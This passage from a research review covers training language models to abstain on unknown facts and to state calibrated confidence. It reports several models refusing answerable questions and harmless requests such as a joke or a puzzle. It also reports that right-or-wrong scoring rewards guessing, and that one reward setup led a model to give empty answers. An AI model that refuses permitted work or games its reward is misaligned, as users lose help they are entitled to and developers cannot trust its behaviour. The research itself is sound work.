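Most of the refusals were reasonable. For 224 of the 252 people, less than 40% of what the ordinary model wrote was true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer, while the Recall Rewrite model declined to answer. The ordinary model was mostly correct about only one of these people, the Brazilian politician Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

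On WildHalu, a set of 500 people, products and other subjects that are often better known, the refusals were less accurate. Recall Rewrite raised the share of true claims from 76.6% to 84.2%, and the model refused 55 requests. The ordinary model's answers were mostly false for 31 of those requests but mostly true for eight. One of the eight was about Lovenox, a common drug for preventing blood clots, and all 21 claims in the ordinary model's answer were true.

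The Recall Rewrite model also still produced false claims. Its description of the Pokémon Glaceon contained 15 false claims and 6 true ones, while the ordinary model's contained 4 false claims.

### Testing whether unknown claims cause the difference

These methods change the length and style of the training answers as well as their facts. To isolate the effect of unknown facts, Becker and colleagues built three training sets, each with the same prompts, 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in which of the tested claims the ordinary answers kept.

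| Share of tested claims that were known | Refused biographies | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first refused often. This is probably because the first training set used refusals where the model lacked knowledge, and its other answers contained only facts the model knew. When the other answers also contained unknown facts, the training data no longer consistently paired missing knowledge with refusal. This fits the relabelling experiment on TriviaQA, in which "I don't know" labels taught the model to abstain selectively only if they matched the questions it couldn't answer.

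The result is good evidence that unknown claims make a model more likely to answer when it shouldn't. It doesn't show that each additional unknown claim does more harm, because the 50% and 0% sets led to almost the same accuracy. The ordinary answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first set and 12.6 in the last. Becker and colleagues ran this test on only one model and one dataset.

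Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies also depends on the refusals in its training data. Becker and colleagues tested the same rule for claims with only 100 refusals included. The model then refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and 43.9% of its claims were true, slightly below UNIT-cut's 45.1%.

### Refusing questions that have answers

Becker and colleagues also used UnknownBench, which mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions contain a false premise, an invented concept or an invented word in place of a real noun. They report precision (the share of refusals that were for unanswerable questions) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions refused). Since half of the questions were answerable, these figures also reveal how often each model refused an answerable one:

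| Kind of unanswerable question | Unanswerable questions refused: ordinary → Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions refused: ordinary → Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Invented word replacing a noun | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Recall Rewrite made the model refuse more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. Overall accuracy rose by about 4 points on invented concepts and 3 on replaced nouns, but fell by 2 on false premises. The model therefore mostly became more likely to refuse, and only slightly better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Some refusals of answerable questions may still have been right, because a 4-billion-parameter model doesn't know every answer.

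*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) tests a model in two passes, first allowing it to refuse questions and then instructing it to answer all of them. The second pass can show whether the model would have correctly answered the questions it refused.

Some of the unnecessary refusals came from errors in the training data. GPT-5 mini had replaced seven answers with refusals although the rule had removed none of their claims. The prompts included a simple logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food that day could have eaten pizza, and requests for a joke and for a drawing of a cat made from text characters. The fine-tuned model then refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. These refusals account for its entire drop on that test, from 57.5% to 54.3%. Its average over four general tests fell by only 0.9 points.

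To reduce over-refusal, Becker and colleagues suggest never replacing an answer with a refusal if all its claims pass the test. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) instead trains the model briefly, checks how the model's knowledge has changed, and uses that change to choose which examples should teach it to refuse.

### Marking doubtful claims instead of cutting them

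A reader may prefer a complete answer with its doubtful parts marked. Wu and colleagues' second method, UNIT-ref, keeps the human answer and adds a note listing up to ten claims that the pre-trained model was uncertain about. The note expresses doubt about most of the answer if there are more than ten such claims, and confidence if there are none.

The note didn't significantly change how accurate or informative the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B were, but it was a poor guide to which claims were false. Wu and colleagues scored the notes by averaging the share of false claims listed and the share of true claims left out. Random notes would score 50%, and the models' notes mostly scored between 50% and 55%.

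The models learned fairly well what Wu and colleagues trained them to do. They scored between 57% and 72% when the researchers used claim-conditioned probability to label claims as certain or uncertain, instead of labeling them as true or false. The main problem was that claim-conditioned probability is only loosely related to truth. Even with the best possible cut-off, its score when applied directly to the answers was rarely above 65%.

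*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a method that cuts or marks claims depending on whether they are true. It starts with the pre-trained model's own answers and uses a larger model to find the errors. In biographies, it removes the false statements. In maths, medical and programming answers, where one step may depend on another, it replaces everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here".

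After training on all four kinds of answer, Llama 3 70B got 87% of the statements and steps it wrote right, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But its answers contained only 25% of the content needed for a complete answer, about half as much as after ordinary fine-tuning. Another version of the method marked doubtful steps as uncertain instead of leaving them out. Its answers were about as complete as those after ordinary fine-tuning, and the unmarked parts were about as accurate as answers that left the doubtful steps out.

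### Combining rewriting with later training

Becker and colleagues' results come from two small models, each fine-tuned on a few thousand examples. The second was OLMo 3 7B, whose developers have published a copy from each stage of their own training. This table compares those copies with models Becker and colleagues trained from the same pre-trained version.

| OLMo 3 7B | Refused biographies | True claims in biographies | Share true, biographies | Share true, WildHalu |
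|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| Developers: after DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Developers: after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 78.5% |
| Becker: original human answers | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 77.9% |
| Becker: Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 82.7% |

Recall Rewrite did best on WildHalu, but on biographies the developers' final model made more true claims, and a higher share of its claims were true. The official chat version of Qwen 3 4B refused almost as many biographies as the Recall Rewrite model (243), but wrote 6,100 true claims in the others, more than twice as many. A cautious model therefore doesn't have to lose half of its true claims. The official models had different and larger training sets, so the comparison doesn't show which part of their training made the difference. Becker and colleagues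 did not test whether putting a model through Recall Rewrite before these later stages would improve it further.

Some developers use related methods in models they release. For Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had the model answer questions drawn from passages in its pre-training data. When its answers were consistently detailed but wrong, Meta generated refusals for it to learn from. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that training examples of hedging, refusal and attributing claims to supplied text improved scores on factual tests without lowering scores on others. The report describes adding these examples to the training data, so its results don't show whether removing unknown claims from the other answers would help.

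## Can models be trained to state uncertainty that holds on new subjects?

Recall Rewrite and similar methods check a model's knowledge one claim at a time. Developers can instead train a model to report how likely its answer is to be right, so readers can discount doubtful answers. This training partly carries over to new subjects, where it usually improves average calibration and makes confidence somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Most of these studies did not measure a separate outcome, sensible abstention, which means declining mainly the questions the model would get wrong.

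### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model scores best under this system by always guessing, however low its confidence, because a guess might earn the point and "I don't know" never does. A model that sometimes answers "I don't know" will therefore score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses, and developers who choose between versions by accuracy will keep the one that guesses.

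Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of science, mathematics, programming and other skills. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades replies out of ten. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some false statements could get 5 or 6.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions first without mentioning the scoring, then with a note that only right answers earned credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

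| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No mention of scoring | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | No mention of scoring | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the note, o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also gave almost four times as many wrong answers. With the note, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got slightly more right than o4-mini.

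GPT-5-mini also seems to have mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong. When told to guess, it attempted about 62 more questions per 100 and gained only about 6 right answers, a success rate of roughly 9%, compared with 43% on the questions it had chosen to answer.

### Announcing the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose adding instructions to each question that tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and that explain the scoring. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. With this penalty, answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. A model that is 80% sure of an answer should therefore answer at the 75% threshold, where it would earn 0.8 −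 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, but abstain at the 90% threshold, where answering would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average.

Some earlier tests also penalised wrong answers, but most didn't give the model the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want to state it in the tests that developers already compete on. They call the desired result "behavioral calibration": the model answers when its chance of being right exceeds the announced threshold and abstains otherwise. It doesn't need to state a probability.

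The 2026 paper tested announced penalties on four models from 2025. It also tested a simple way to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it finds that its two replies disagree. This table shows average scores per question, where 1 would mean every answer was right.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not announced | The same, with the agreement check | Score with a 1-point penalty, not announced | Penalty announced | Penalty announced, with the agreement check |
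|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The agreement check improved every model's score when wrong answers were penalized. It also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

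Announcing the penalty also improved all four scores, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But they overestimated their chances of meeting it and still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model without the agreement check scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Objections to the scoring argument

Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without an announced penalty for wrong answers are closer to ordinary use in one respect, since people rarely specify a penalty when they ask a question. A model could learn to follow announced confidence thresholds and still guess freely in normal conversation. Their experiments changed only the prompts given to already trained models, so they can't show whether training with announced penalties would make a model more cautious in other settings.

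The threshold can also seem arbitrary, because the harm of a wrong answer depends on who is asking and why. Kalai and colleagues reply that grading is objective as long as the threshold is announced, even if someone picks it at random. They accept that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedging and the size of errors, but they consider three categories an improvement on two.

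Kalai and colleagues argue that better web search and larger models will not eliminate the problem by bringing accuracy close to 100%, because some questions will remain unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. They add that right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess whenever a search fails.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models, like benchmarks, can encourage guessing, because they learn from human judges who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A developer who trains with such a reward model could change every benchmark and still teach the language model to sound sure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the argument for general readers, states that evaluations set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause hallucinations. The SimpleQA results support the point about incentives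 but don't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from benchmarks.

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute confident errors, among other failures, to training and testing that score each answer separately, without checking whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. They propose rewarding consistency across groups of answers, in addition to ordinary training. This could reduce errors that change with the wording of a question, but consistency alone wouldn't expose a false belief that a model repeats every time.

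### Teaching a model to write calibrated numbers

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to state a confidence that matches its past accuracy. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They used academic questions from MMLU-Pro, maths problems from GSM8K and trivia from TriviaQA, and built a target confidence for each question in four steps:

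1. Sample ten answers from the model and find the most common one.
2. Calculate the share of the ten that match it, which measures output consistency.
3. Find how often the most common answer was right across all questions in the dataset with the same share.
4. Use that accuracy as the target, after adding or subtracting a random amount of up to 0.05.

On MMLU-Pro, for example, if eight of the model's ten answers to a question match, that answer might have only a 35% chance of being correct. The model would then learn to write about 0.35 after it. The fine-tuning always used the model's own most common answer, right or wrong, so it did not teach new facts, and accuracy hardly changed.

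Steyvers and colleagues call the third step factual calibration. Without it, a model learns to report its raw consistency, which overstates its accuracy because models repeat many of their errors. The step cut GPT-4.1-mini's expected calibration error by 0.27 on new questions from the training subjects. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, the error was 0.05 with the step and 0.31 without it. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not change, probably because the step mostly rescales the confidence values and leaves the questions in a similar order.

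The full procedure cut calibration error on the training subjects by 0.57 and raised AUROC by 0.17 compared with the original model. The drop in calibration error would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions, because Steyvers and colleagues balanced the data by removing many questions on which all ten answers agreed. The remaining questions were harder, and the original model was extremely overconfident on them.

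The gains were much smaller on new subjects. The researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical cases (MetaMedQA) and legal reasoning (LegalBench). They also tried a second kind of training, in which the model chooses which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly.

| New subject | Measure | Before training | Trained to state a number | Trained on both tasks |
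|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Medicine | Calibration error | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Law | Calibration error | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Misconceptions | AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Law | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Training the model only to state a number lowered the average calibration error by just 0.03, and raised it on misconceptions. AUROC rose on all three subjects, by an average of 0.05, so the model's ranking of its answers carried over more reliably than the numbers themselves. The numbers probably carried over less well because the same consistency corresponds to different accuracy in different subjects, and the model learned the conversion only for its training subjects. For example, eight matching answers out of ten might mean 35% accuracy on hard academic questions and 80% on easier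 ones. This explanation fits the finding by Yax and colleagues that, on unfamiliar questions, trained confidence follows consistency more than accuracy.

The skill did not transfer reliably from one form of the task to another. Models trained to state their confidence as a number did not get better at choosing which of two questions they were more confident about, and training models to choose did not improve the numbers they stated. Training on both tasks gave GPT-4.1-mini and Llama better stated confidence on new subjects than training on numbers alone, but it left Llama worse at choosing than a version trained only to choose. Steyvers and colleagues did not test whether any of this training helped a model abstain.

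### A reward for accuracy and honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can train a model's answers and its stated confidence together. The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it ignores confidence altogether. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward:

Reward = c − (q − c)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1.

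Suppose a user asks where an obscure botanist was born. Given what the model has learned, "Leeds" has a 70% chance of being right and "York" has a 20% chance. The average rewards would be:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| Leeds | 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| Leeds | 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
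| York | 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| An answer certain to be wrong | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The model does best by giving the likelier answer and stating its true chance of being right. This holds for any question, because the average reward for an answer with a chance *p* of being right simplifies to:

Average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The first term grows as the answer becomes more likely to be correct, and the second is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance that the answer is correct.

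Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, answering "Leeds" with 70% confidence, when it has a 70% chance of being right, would score −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the Brier penalty, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with no confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

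The logarithmic score, another common measure of confidence, can also favour deliberate errors, even when combined with a point for a right answer. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns 0. The Brier penalty avoids this because it never exceeds the point earned for a right answer.

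### Results on unseen datasets

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. After reasoning and answering, the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then gave its confidence as a number. On HotpotQA itself, calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained with the ordinary reward, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%).

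They then tested both models on six datasets that were not in the training data. In each pair of figures, the ordinary reward comes first and the reward with the Brier penalty second.

| Unseen dataset | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12%, 12% | 0.88, 0.34 | 0.50, 0.60 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 62%, 61% | 0.38, 0.06 | 0.50, 0.73 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91%, 91% | 0.09, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.73 |
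| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 40%, 42% | 0.60, 0.16 | 0.50, 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 39%, 45% | 0.61, 0.19 | 0.50, 0.72 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 80%, 86% | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.74 |
| Average | 54%, 56% | 0.46, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.68 |

The new reward more than halved the average calibration error. It also gave the model some ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, which the model trained with the ordinary reward lacked. Before either kind of training, the model had an average calibration error of 0.40 and an AUROC of 0.54, so the ordinary reward had made its confidence slightly worse.

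The CommonsenseQA results show why calibration error and AUROC should be reported separately. The ordinary model stated 85–100% confidence on nearly everything. Its calibration looked excellent because it was right about 91% of the time on this dataset, but its confidence gave no information about which answers were wrong. The model trained with the Brier penalty had a much worse calibration error but a much better AUROC.

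The remaining errors resemble the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues found in other models. On SimpleQA, the model was right 12% of the time, and its average stated confidence was about 46% if its calibration error came entirely from overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time, and its average stated confidence was about 61% if its error came entirely from underconfidence. Under those assumptions, its confidence was only about 15 points higher on CommonsenseQA, while its accuracy was 79 points higher.

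The SimpleQA result is the most relevant to facts a model never learned, and it is one of the weakest, with an AUROC of 0.60, only a little better than chance. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, matched that AUROC and had a calibration error of 0.06 on SimpleQA. But its calibration error was 0.63 on GSM8K, apparently because it gave low scores to most answers, including the many right ones. Low scores for most answers would also explain the small error on SimpleQA, where nearly every answer is wrong.

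The subject of the training data also mattered. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with the same reward on maths problems, its calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.54 and its AUROC was 0.52. Both figures were much better on TriviaQA, at 0.10 and 0.67.

To find out whether the gains came from the reward or the written analysis, the researchers tested each separately. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its average calibration error on the unseen datasets from 0.46 to 0.39. The model trained with the new reward reached 0.26 without the analysis and 0.21 with it, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

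All these tests use single questions. An agent, which takes many steps and uses tools to complete a task, also has to judge whether its earlier steps were sound. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task. These agents had not been through Damani and colleagues' training, so the results are not evidence against that method.

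### From stated confidence to abstention

The reward with the Brier penalty doesn't teach a model to abstain. Any answer with some chance of being right earns a positive average reward if the model states that chance honestly, so the model should always answer. A developer could hide answers whose stated confidence falls below a cut-off, but the cut-off would be unreliable on unfamiliar subjects. On SimpleQA, where stated confidence was far above accuracy, a cut-off of 40% would probably let through many wrong answers.

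Abstention rewards directly train a model to decide whether to answer. Damani and colleagues tried one that gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. They then told the trained model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. On the unseen datasets, its calibration error was 0.35 and its AUROC 0.59, better than with the ordinary reward but worse than with the Brier penalty. Under this abstention reward, answering earns more on average than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so the model isn't trained to distinguish 60% from 90%. Damani and colleagues add that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop improving because it no longer attempts them.

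This comparison doesn't show which reward leads to more sensible abstention, because the test didn't allow models to abstain. Wei and colleagues provide better evidence. Training Llama with their abstention reward removed most of its wrong answers and almost none of its right ones on factual datasets that were mostly absent from training. Abstention can therefore carry over to new factual questions.

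Training a model to reason without rewarding it for abstaining can make it worse at abstaining. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 set of tests on which fine-tuning for reasoning often had this effect. This agrees with what Shi and colleagues found after ordinary maths training.

Developers now publish aims and measures that favour admitting ignorance over giving a wrong answer. According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is, so it can't determine how confident a model should be before it answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 document on the model's abilities and risks, uses a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. A model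 maximises this score by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold may suit a trivia question but is too low for a question about a drug dose.
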